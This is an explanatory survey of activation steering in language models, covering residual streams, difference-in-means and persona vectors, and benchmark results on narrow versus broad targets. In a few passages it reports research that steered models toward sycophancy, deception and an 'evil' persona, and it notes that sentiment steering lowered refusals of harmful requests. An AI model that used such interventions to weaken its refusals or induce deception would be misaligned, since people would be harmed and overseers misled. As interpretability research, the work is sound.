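# Steering Language Models Toward Specific Concepts

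## What steering changes inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The trained weights stay the same, and the prompt can too. The person steering the model adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the ones the model computes, which shifts the text toward some topic, tone or habit. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector for weddings and added it to GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they added the vector at the best point in the model, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

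Weddings are a narrow concept. Other researchers have steered models toward whole characters, such as a flatterer or a villain. Researchers disagree about how well steering can target a narrow concept without changing the rest of a model's behaviour.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the steps for the transformer, the standard design for language models. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so "cat" might become 1777. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector according to the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability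 for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's activation. A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, therefore, the activation is the sum of the original table entry and whatever the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer usually makes two additions:

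a = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = a + MLP(LN(a))

Here h is the activation that enters the layer, and LN is a rescaling step. Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The residual stream holds a few hundred numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

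According to Elhage and colleagues, information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. This makes steering possible, because a vector added at layer 15 is still present at layer 16, and the later layers process it just as they process what earlier layers have added.

### The steering operation

The basic operation is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

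Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the output toward the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. Researchers call steering rank-1 when it uses the same v for every input.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, with h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Then h′ = (1 + 3, 2 + 4) = (4, 6). We can measure how much of v an activation contains by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of v and adding the results. This gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 before steering and 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2 afterwards. The sum rises by 5, the value of α, because this v has length one.

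Now suppose that the same model represents a second concept along the direction (1, 0). Steering along v has also raised the reading for that concept from 1 to 4. Only a concept at a right angle to v keeps its old reading. Along (−0.8, 0.6), for example, the reading is 0.4 both before and after. Braun calls the overlapping case entanglement, and cites earlier work in which steering toward positive sentiment also made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Steering can still change how the model uses a concept at a right angle to v, because the later layers do more than add. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that two concepts can lie in different directions without the model using them independently. Testing for independence requires steering along one direction and watching the other behaviour.

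The size of α means little by itself, because some researchers rescale v to length one before adding it and others keep its original length. A strength of 2 can therefore add a much larger vector in one paper than in another.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt also changes a model's activations, but only through the text the model reads. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, so the effect lasts until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights. Like fine-tuning, steering acts inside the model, but setting α to zero removes its effect, and raising or lowering α adjusts its strength. Steering also requires access to the activations, which people who can only send messages to the model don't have.

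Steering vectors and system prompts can be combined, though not always well. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested vectors for seven behaviours together with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to oneself), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt raised this to 0.79, and the prompt plus the vector raised it to 0.93. On the same kind of test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the vector failed. Adding it without a prompt lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it.

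Prompting tends to perform best in direct comparisons of the methods. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison on two small Gemma models, found prompting ahead of every alternative, with fine-tuning second. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found prompting ahead overall on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and steering fell furthest behind when the target was a specific wording. These comparisons provide no evidence that steering is the easiest way to make a model produce a given sentence, though they cover only small open models and the ranking may not hold for much larger ones.

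The case for steering has to rest on other advantages. Wu and colleagues note that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, that further training can undo fine-tuning, and that neither method is interpretable. Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Turner and colleagues add a more speculative argument about a hypothetical model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. No text in its training data was both eloquent and mathematical, so perhaps no prompt would produce such text, but steering might activate both abilities at once. The results in favour of prompting make this argument harder to rely on.

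### Concepts as directions

Adding one list of numbers to a model's activations can make it write about weddings. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". If the model has a wedding direction, moving an activation along it should make the text more about weddings.

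In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept the network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and moving an activation in a straight line cannot take it around a circle. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version has a lot of support but is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept does not count against the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

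How accurately a classifier can read a concept from a model's activations can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but the same kind of classifier could tell "my" stones from "your" stones 99% of the time. The activations contained the information in both cases, but defining the stones by color did not match how the model represented them.

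Two gaps in the theory of linear directions matter especially for narrow steering. The main mathematical results supporting linear directions cover only a model's last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, while steering usually works best in the middle layers. The best-known formal treatment defines a concept by pairs of opposites, such as "king" and "queen", so it does not extend naturally to the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

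The hypothesis is therefore a working assumption, and Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that use it this way to justify their methods. Successfully steering a model with a vector is evidence about only one concept at one layer of that model, so other concepts have to be tested separately.

### Difference-in-means

To steer toward a concept, one first needs its direction. The simplest method is difference-in-means, or DiffMean. Collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, run them all through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer. Then subtract one average from the other:

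v = (1/n⁺) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ h(x⁻)

The first sum runs over the n⁺ texts with the concept and the second over the n⁻ texts without it. If the activations with the concept are (3, 1) and (5, 3), their average is (4, 2). If the activations without the concept are (1, 2) and (1, 0), their average is (1, 1), and the steering vector is the difference, (3, 1). Computing the vector this way requires no training, unlike the methods that learn a vector by optimisation.

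Subtraction cancels what the two sets of texts have in common and keeps whatever differs between them on average, including differences the researcher didn't intend. If all the texts about weddings are cheerful and all the others are dry, the result is partly a vector for cheerfulness. Researchers therefore prefer contrast pairs, two texts as alike as possible apart from the concept. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiple-choice question twice, with only the answer letter changed.

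The method developed quickly. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues took the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In December, Panickssery and colleagues averaged these differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet toward the Golden Gate Bridge. Their direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to break activations into features.

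### How a persona vector is made

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the procedure for making one in 2025, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses it for 20 concepts. A person first defines the trait in a few sentences. A language model (GPT-5 in the 2026 paper) then uses the definition to write five pairs of instructions, with one in each pair telling a model to show the trait and the other telling it not to. It also writes 100 questions for the model to answer and a separate set for testing the finished vector.

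The model to be steered then answers every question under every instruction, which goes in as a system prompt. Five pairs and 100 questions give 500 pairs of answers. For each answer the researchers average the activations over all the tokens of the response, and subtract the average for the answer without the trait from the average for the answer with it. The persona vector is the mean of the 500 differences:

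v = (1/500) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

Robertson and colleagues do this at every layer, so each layer has its own candidate vector. They also record the activation at the last token of the prompt. They use that activation to predict which layers are worth trying, but steer with the response averages because those work better.

The written definition determines what the 500 answers have in common. The definition of "sycophantic" includes praise, agreement, and views that shift to match the user's even at the cost of accuracy, and the instructions can elicit all of these together. But the target does not have to be a character. One of the 20 concepts is "Golden Gate-centric", defined as an obsession with the bridge that comes up in unrelated answers.

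### Broad and narrow targets

Sycophancy is a broad steering target, as an early sample from Panickssery and colleagues shows. They told Llama 2 that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its opinion. With the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, the model called this a great idea and praised the variety of sweet treats. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and explained that desserts are high in sugar and fat. The answer at strength 2 both flatters the user's idea and agrees with a bad claim, and the vector provides no way to select one of these effects without the other.

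Vennemeyer and colleagues treat praise and false agreement as separate behaviours. In their example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. The reply contains both behaviours, but it could have contained either one alone, so praise of the user is a narrower target than sycophancy. The Golden Gate Bridge is narrow in another way, because it fixes the subject but leaves the wording open. Xu and colleagues include a target that fixes the wording, requiring the model to express enthusiasm by using the word "hooray".

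This kind of control has practical uses. A developer may want a model to stop endorsing false claims but still agree with users who are right, and a vector that pushes against agreement in general would reduce both kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues also warn that reducing false agreement does not necessarily reduce flattery, so a developer who has treated one may wrongly believe that the other is gone. Researchers can use a narrow vector to test whether two behaviours share a mechanism, by steering one and measuring the other. A narrow target can also be easier to check. Anyone can search an answer for the word "hooray", but deciding whether the answer is enthusiastic takes judgement, and an enthusiastic answer may not contain the word.

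## Deciding how specific the target is

Anyone steering a model has to decide what will count as success before collecting examples. A vector that reliably makes answers enthusiastic may almost never produce the word "hooray". This could be because the target is narrow or because of how researchers make the vector, and the two causes are easy to confuse.

### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Researchers often call their steering methods fine-grained, and they mean at least three things by it. Some mean that the target is a narrow concept, such as a place or a required word. Others mean that the intervention changes only a small part of the network. *DISCO* (2025), for example, adds vectors to the outputs of chosen functions inside the model, and one version of *CorrSteer* (2025) steers with only the sparse autoencoder feature whose activity correlates most strongly with good performance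 on the task. "Fine-grained" can also mean that the size of an effect can be set precisely. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tried a range of steering strengths for answer length, because an answer can be slightly or much shorter.

A method can be fine-grained in one of these ways and coarse in the others. Adding a persona vector at one layer directly changes only a small part of the network, but it can change the model's whole manner. Setting α to 1.7 instead of 2 controls the amount of steering precisely, but the vector may affect several behaviours at once. Directional granularity is a separate measure, a ratio that describes how much a concept's direction changes from one input to another. Testing whether a vector can produce "hooray" on request shows whether it can target a narrow concept.

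### One aim at three levels

Xu and colleagues tested narrowness directly. In their benchmark, SteerEval, the same aim appears at three levels of specificity:

| Domain | What to express | How to express it | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebratory emphasis | "hooray" |
| Personality | Autonomy | Presenting decisions as one's own | "self-authored" |
| Language features | Redundancy | Restating a point at once in other words | "(i.e.," |

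A target such as enthusiasm can be defined at three levels. At the broadest, an answer succeeds if it sounds excited in any way. At the middle level it has to celebrate something, so "What a triumph!" counts but a quiet "I love this subject" does not. At the narrowest it must contain the word "hooray". The levels don't nest perfectly, since a sarcastic "hooray" contains the word without any enthusiasm. Xu and colleagues borrowed this division from David Marr, who studied vision by asking what a system computes, what procedure it uses, and how the hardware carries that procedure out.

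Each of the three domains has eight concepts at each level, which makes 72 concepts. Each concept has 70 questions for building a vector, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. That gives 7,560 questions, each with one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite.

A language model wrote nearly all of this material, and two steps in the procedure affect how to read the results. The model first rewrote each question to invite a neighbouring concept instead of the target. In the example Xu and colleagues gave it, the target is pride, and a question about how someone achieved success becomes a question about the mentors and teammates who helped. An ordinary reply would express gratitude, so steering has to work against the question. The model then wrote the two answers, each under 100 tokens, sharing as much wording as possible. In the proud answer, the speaker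 drove the project and carried it across the finish line. The other answer gives the teammates both roles and adds the speaker's gratitude, but changes little else. Human reviewers checked a fifth of the data and accepted 94.1% of what they checked.

Another language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 4 on the concept (C), on relevance to the instruction (I) and on fluency (F). Xu and colleagues combined the scores with the harmonic mean:

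score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets a combined score of 2, whereas an ordinary average would be 3. If the concept score is zero, the combined score is also zero, however fluent the answer is.

### The drop at the last level

These scores are for Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models Xu and colleagues steered, and are averages across the three domains in their results table. RePS trains the steering vector on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers.

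| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

The averages in the paper's text differ from those in its table. For difference-in-means, the text gives 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the narrowest. The text's figures for both difference-in-means and RePS match an average over four domains, including a supplementary one on reasoning patterns where both methods scored lower. The table is the better guide to the benchmark's three main domains.

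Xu and colleagues conclude that steering gets systematically worse as the target becomes more specific, but the table shows a more sudden drop. The difference-in-means score falls little when the target narrows from an aim to a way of expressing it, and it doesn't fall at all on Qwen-2.5-7B (2.69 to 2.70) or Llama-3.1-8B (2.68 to 2.83). When the target becomes an exact marker, the score falls to 0.14 on Qwen and 0.16 on Llama.

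The chosen steering strengths help explain these near-zero scores. Xu and colleagues used the five validation questions to search for the best strength for each concept. For difference-in-means on Gemma, the chosen strength was never below 3 at the two broader levels, but for 18 of the 24 exact markers it was 1, the lowest value in the tables. The steered answers scored almost as well for relevance and fluency as unsteered ones. Apparently no strength in the search produced the marker, so the search selected one that barely changed the model's answers. Xu and colleagues report that the concept score often stayed low even when steering was strong enough to damage the answers.

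RePS shows that adding one vector can produce exact markers at least sometimes. But it scored only about 1.0 on Qwen and Llama, and on Gemma the markers came with a drop in fluency from 3.68 without steering to 3.03.

Faulty scoring probably didn't cause the drop. When people rated a sample of 432 answers, the judge's scores matched theirs most closely on exact markers, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.81 at the broadest level. The scoring guide suits themes better than markers, because a passing mention of the concept earns only 2 and full marks require it to dominate the answer. One "hooray" in a long reply might get half marks. But prompting scored about 3 under the same guide, so the guide can't account for a score as low as 0.09.

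Rarity is harder to rule out. SteerEval's generation instructions called for markers that a model would be unlikely to produce unprompted, including obscure terms and unusual punctuation. The narrowest targets are so also the rarest, and the benchmark can't separate narrowness from rarity. A common word such as "because" is as exact a marker as "self-authored" and might be much easier to steer toward.

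### Abstraction and specificity

A larger experiment found a similar weakness with different targets. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, using the same 50 prompts for each. They made the vectors by difference-in-means and by training a linear classifier, and tried 45 strengths for one method and 18 for the other, which produced 1.42 million answers. A language model then labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt). The researchers excluded combinations of prompt and concept that succeeded without steering.

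They sorted the concepts into three groups of 50 by level of abstraction. Low-level concepts are surface features such as emoji or bold type. Mid-level concepts concern how the answer proceeds, such as asking a clarifying question. High-level concepts include personas, topics and overall framing. Success rates for difference-in-means were:

| Model | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
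| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The classifier vectors gave the same order on all three models, with low-level concepts well behind and mid-level ones slightly ahead. The percentages are low partly because they pool every strength the researchers tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so they are a poor measure of how often steering works at a well-chosen strength.

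Abstraction and specificity are different properties, so these results aren't clear evidence that narrow targets are harder. Fan and colleagues' high-level group includes "response mentions physics" and "response mentions music", which are narrow topics much like the Golden Gate Bridge. Their low-level group includes writing the whole answer in Chinese, which affects every word. It also includes the fixed phrase "it is worth noting" and a requirement of exactly three bullet points, which the researchers expected to be nearly impossible. Steering succeeded about twice as often in the high-level group as in the low-level group. The published rates are averages over whole groups, though, so we can't tell from them whether "mentions music" did better than the persona of a lawyer, or whether "it is worth noting" did worse than Chinese.

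Fan and colleagues also found a way to predict early in an answer whether steering toward a particular target will work. They trained a classifier to predict the outcome of the full answer by comparing the activations of the steered and unsteered model over the first six generated tokens. For concepts it had not seen in training, the classifier scored about 0.7 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, where 1 is perfect. When they used its predictions to choose which steering strengths to try, they got about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

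In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) divided the targets differently. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and compared the results with prompting the same model. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It fell well behind for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and further behind for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

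Bas and Novak think Marie Curie is a harder target than extraversion because imitating her requires facts about her life and work, not because she is a much narrower target. In their view, a steering vector can shift a tendency the model already has but can't supply that knowledge. Mentioning physics in an answer requires far less knowledge, so a narrow topic may be easy to steer toward even though a particular person is hard.

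Bas and Novak's evidence on formatting is inconsistent. They conclude that steering is ineffective for precise formatting, but in their experiment on steering strength, formatting cues and stock characters reached the highest peak scores. Results also varied widely between cues. Steering toward double spacing worked, while steering toward capital letters often left the model below its baseline. They applied all the vectors at layer 15 and suggest that formatting might respond better at another depth. Steering also reduced the relevance of the answers to an average of 44 out of 100, compared with about 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. Some of the high trait scores may therefore come from answers that strayed from the question.

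Bas and Novak found no relationship across 50 behaviours between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well the resulting vector worked (a correlation of −0.045), so this distance did not predict a target's difficulty. More examples did help, because vectors made from larger sets could be used at higher strengths before the answers degraded.

### A narrow target or a diluted signal

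The word "hooray" may be only one token in a hundred-token answer. If the steering vector is an average over the whole answer, as in the persona-vector procedure, that token contributes a hundredth of the result. Enthusiasm, by contrast, can affect word choice throughout the answer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the general weakness that averaging over tokens dilutes signals active in only a few of them.

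Dilution is harmful when the average also contains something besides the target. A larger α can make up for the vector's lost length, but it can't correct the vector's direction. Suppose that "hooray" changes the activation by (10, 0) on one token out of 100, and that a slight difference in tone between the two sets of answers changes it by (0, 0.2) on every token. The averaged difference is (0.1, 0.2), which points more toward the tone than toward the word. SteerEval's closely matched answers reduce such unwanted differences but can't remove all of them, because the activation of each later token depends on the words before it.

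Experiments on other targets support the idea that the choice of tokens matters. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that steering performance across 512 concepts varied with the token the activations came from, and that difference-in-means and several other methods showed a similar trend. The best choice seems to depend on how widely the concept spreads through the text. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for the output language worked better when the researchers averaged over all the tokens than when they used only the last one, which makes sense because language is a property of the whole text. In *CorrSteer*, by contrast, taking each feature's peak activation worked better than averaging on tasks with multi-token answers, although that choice concerned which features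 to steer with rather than how to build a vector.

Researchers have also steered toward particular words with vectors taken from a single position. Stolfo and colleagues ran the same request with and without an instruction, such as one to include a given word, and took the difference between the activations at the last token of the prompt. At that point the model has read the instruction but has not begun its answer, so the difference reflects the instruction as a whole, whereas one word contributes little to an average over a response. These vectors improved compliance with instructions about word inclusion. For formatting instructions, such as using lowercase letters or valid JSON, they raised compliance from roughly 10% to 30% when the prompt did not mention the format. This was only part of the effect of stating the instruction in the prompt, which gave 60 to 90% compliance.

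In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) steered models toward single nouns using contrast pairs modelled on a guessing game. To move a model from "treasury" to "bank", they asked it to guess a word from clues for "bank" (money, finance, teller, account) and then from clues for "treasury" (money, finance, bonds, reserve). They took the difference between the activations at the final token of each prompt and averaged it over about 130 pairs. The steered model then completed sentences, and a judge scored the shift toward the target from 0 to 2. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.28 when the sentence already suggested the target, 0.66 when it suggested the neighbouring word and 0.18 when it suggested something unrelated. A simpler vector, the difference between the two words' input embeddings, scored only 0.43 on sentences that suggested the target and did more damage to fluency.

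This is evidence that a vector can favour one word over its neighbours, but the task was easier than SteerEval's. The sentences stopped where a noun like "bank" would fit, while SteerEval requires the model to work "hooray" into an open answer. The score of 0.66 is more informative than the 1.28 because it comes from sentences where the context favoured something else. The judge rewarded a shift toward the concept, so an answer could earn credit without the exact word.

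Dilution can't explain every failure with surface features. Bas and Novak got poor results even with capital letters, which run through an entire answer and so should survive averaging well. The steering operation itself may be part of the difficulty. It usually adds the same vector at every step of the answer, but a marker has to appear once, in a suitable place, and then stop. The push must be strong enough to produce the marker, but if it is too strong it may keep producing it. In Fan and colleagues' example of over-steering toward emoji, the reply to a question about machine learning is just a row of emoji. A target such as exactly three bullet points is harder still, because the model has to keep count while the push stays constant.

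The near-zero scores for difference-in-means are therefore weak evidence that models can't be steered toward narrow concepts. RePS did much better with the same markers, which suggests that much of the failure comes from how the vector is built. Xu and colleagues did not test the dilution explanation directly, which would require taking vectors for "hooray" from different tokens of the same SteerEval pairs and changing nothing else. A model also has more ways to bring up a narrow topic than to use a required word. It can bring up the Golden Gate Bridge at many points in an answer, through fog, cables, traffic or San Francisco, but it can meet the "hooray" target only by using that exact word.

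### Writing the definition

A usable definition specifies whether the target is a subject, a manner, an exact marker or a count, then lists the things most likely to be mistaken for it. Wang and colleagues required each candidate neighbour to belong to the same domain as the target, to be a different word and not just a synonym, and to be likely to be confused with the target by a player in the guessing game. "Treasury" meets all three requirements for "bank", as does "hospital" for "clinic".

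For each neighbour, the writer lists what it shares with the target and what sets the two apart. A bank and a treasury both deal with money and finance, but a bank has tellers and a treasury issues government bonds. The writer puts the shared features in both halves of every contrast pair, so that subtraction cancels them and leaves the distinguishing features. Contrasting "bank" with a random word such as "giraffe" would leave money and finance in the vector, which might then steer toward finance in general.

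The model may not separate two concepts where a person would. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of clue list apart from the model's activations, and discarded the material when the classifier did badly. Concrete nouns passed easily, but abstract ones such as "ambiguity" and "luck" generally did worse. When a model's activations barely distinguish a target from its neighbour, choosing different examples or changing the definition makes more sense than raising the steering strength.

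For the Golden Gate Bridge, the definition might read: "The answer mentions the Golden Gate Bridge by name, or describes something true only of that bridge, and still answers the question. Answers about San Francisco, the Bay Bridge or suspension bridges in general do not count." The excluded subjects supply both the negative examples for the vector and test questions. If the model brings up the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about dinner, it is responding to the vector, but if it talks about the Bay Bridge just as much, the vector has captured bridges in general.

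When the target is an exact marker, the neighbours to rule out are other ways of achieving the same effect, as in this description: "The answer uses the word 'hooray' sincerely at least once and still answers the question. Exclamation marks, 'hurrah' and a generally cheerful tone do not count."

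## Why a persona vector changes more than one concept

A written definition of a concept can exclude the Bay Bridge or a generally cheerful tone, but the persona-vector procedure doesn't enforce that exclusion. The average difference includes whatever separates the two sets of answers, so a persona vector usually changes several concepts at once.

### What an average difference contains

Suppose that three features of an answer each have their own direction in the model, all of length one and at right angles to one another. The first, f₁, is the target. The second, f₂, is an upbeat tone, and the third, f₃, is the length of the answer. Instructions to show the trait raise the target feature by 2 on average, but they also make the answers more upbeat and longer, which raises each of those features by 1. The difference between the two averages is then:

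v = 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine between v and the target is 2/√(2² + 1² + 1²), or about 0.82. Even with a cosine this high, v moves tone and length each half as far as it moves the target, at any steering strength.

The vector can also contain many small unwanted parts. If the instructions raise the target by 2 and sixteen other features by 0.5 each, the cosine falls to 0.71. Each of those other features moves only a quarter as far as the target, so someone checking them one by one might find nothing alarming.

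Collecting more answers removes only accidental differences. If the instructions make nearly every answer longer, the average will include that extra length whether it covers 500 pairs or 5,000. Some traits almost always bring a difference like this with them. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made persona vectors for 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, and their description of "apathetic" includes giving minimal effort. Apathetic answers will tend to be short, so a vector for apathy will probably contain brevity too.

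The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of instructions for the trait "consistent", which means a preference for routine and tradition. The positive instruction asks for conventional methods, and the negative one asks for novel and unconventional methods. Because neither asks for a neutral answer, subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives a vector that pushes away from novelty as well as toward tradition. Someone who wanted only the push toward tradition would get both.

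The mixture gets worse when the instructions bring out the trait only some of the time. Zeng and colleagues wanted a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but the model refused to write evil answers. They took the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to put completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent, then added it to the original model. Even in the fine-tuned version, the supposedly evil answers averaged 56 out of 100 for evil, with a standard deviation of 41, so some were very evil and others barely evil. In the example above, suppose the instructions change tone and length in every answer but bring out the target in only half of them. The target's coefficient drops from 2 to 1, so the vector becomes f₁ + f₂ + f₃. Its cosine with the target is 0.58, and adding it moves all three features equally.

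### Traits made of unlike parts

A trait can be a mixture even when the examples are perfect, because its definition combines several behaviours. In the Big Five, the most widely used personality framework in psychology, a person's score on each broad trait adds up their responses to statements about different behaviours. The statements for extraversion include "I start conversations" and "I don't mind being the center of attention". A person can agree with the first and disagree with the second.

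In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) derived directions for these five traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Hamlet and Tony Soprano. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered ten ordinary questions in the manner of each character. For each trait, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression to predict the score from the averaged activations. The regression's weights give the trait's direction.

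Two characters can reach the same extraversion score through different answers, one by being talkative and the other by enjoying attention. Averaging them produces a direction for a personality that neither has. Frising and Balcells suggest this is one reason their vectors steered weakly. When the model had to choose five of ten statements to describe itself, steering moved its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the choices matched that description at every steering strength. The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers.

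They did not test this explanation, and they offer others, including that a trait may occupy several dimensions or have no linear direction at all. Feng and colleagues' results count against it as an explanation for weak steering. They used the persona-vector procedure for the same five traits and steered Llama-3-8B strongly in open-ended answers. Steering averaged 9.60 out of 10 on a test that adds the scores for the two ends of each trait, and fine-tuning averaged 9.61. Feng and colleagues steered throughout the answer, whereas Frising and Balcells added their vectors only at the last token of the prompt, which may explain much of the difference.

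A vector that combines unlike items can therefore still be strong, but it is a poor tool for changing any one of them alone. Someone who uses an extraversion vector to make a model start conversations should also expect attention-seeking and talk about parties, because all of these counted equally in the scores that defined the direction.

### Traits whose directions overlap

Separate traits can also share part of their directions. Feng and colleagues made vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B, ten in all, and describe them as approximately orthogonal, meaning close to right angles. Some pairs are far from it:

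| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 |

Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to associations and stereotypes in the training text, which often describes calm people as steady and anxious people as distracted. But the overlap could also arise when the model writes the contrasting answers. If it is told to be calm, it may write answers that also sound dependable, so the average includes both traits. The cosines can't be used to distinguish these causes. Better examples could make the vector narrower if the overlap comes from the answers, but they may not be enough if the model itself represents calmness partly as dependability.

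In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) measured how much five trait directions have in common. They computed difference-in-means directions from texts labelled high or low on each trait, combined these across layers into one direction per trait, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and gives each one's share of the variation. In four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five traits.

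Any five vectors would show some of that concentration. If five vectors of equal length were all at right angles to one another, the top three components would account for 60% of the variation, or 75% if the analysis first subtracts the vectors' average, as it usually does. The measured shares are well above both figures. Five vectors that lie almost entirely in so few dimensions also cannot all be at right angles, so some of the traits must overlap.

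Frising and Balcells, by contrast, found that their five trait directions had little in common. They used different models and data, but the method may also be responsible. If most of the calm characters in a dataset are also dependable, a mean difference for calmness includes dependability, along with everything else that sets those characters apart. A regression finds whatever best predicts the calmness score, and it can give dependability little weight if something else predicts the score better. Directions from regression can therefore look less mixed with other traits than mean differences taken from the same activations. They may be less useful for steering, though, because a direction that predicts a trait well doesn't necessarily produce it.

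### How far the other trait moves

The overlap between two vectors doesn't show how much the model's behaviour will change. Feng and colleagues measured the change for nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60. They added only the nervousness vector and had a language model score the answers for both traits from 0 to 100.

| Steering strength | Nervousness | Carelessness |
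|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At strength 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% of the main one. Feng and colleagues call the side effect predictable and manageable. The 18% figure is the best evidence in favour of broad vectors, and it is much smaller than a cosine of 0.60 might suggest. But the percentage depends on the strength. At strength 1, the same table shows nervousness rising by 32.6 points and carelessness by 7.7, or 24% as much.

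They base their case for predictability on a second experiment, in which they added the vectors for inventiveness and nervousness together at strength 1. Alone, the inventiveness vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervousness vector raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. Inventiveness and nervousness also each scored within a point of their results under separate steering. The nervousness vector alone left inventiveness almost unchanged, at 63.1 compared with 63.3, so it didn't affect every other trait.

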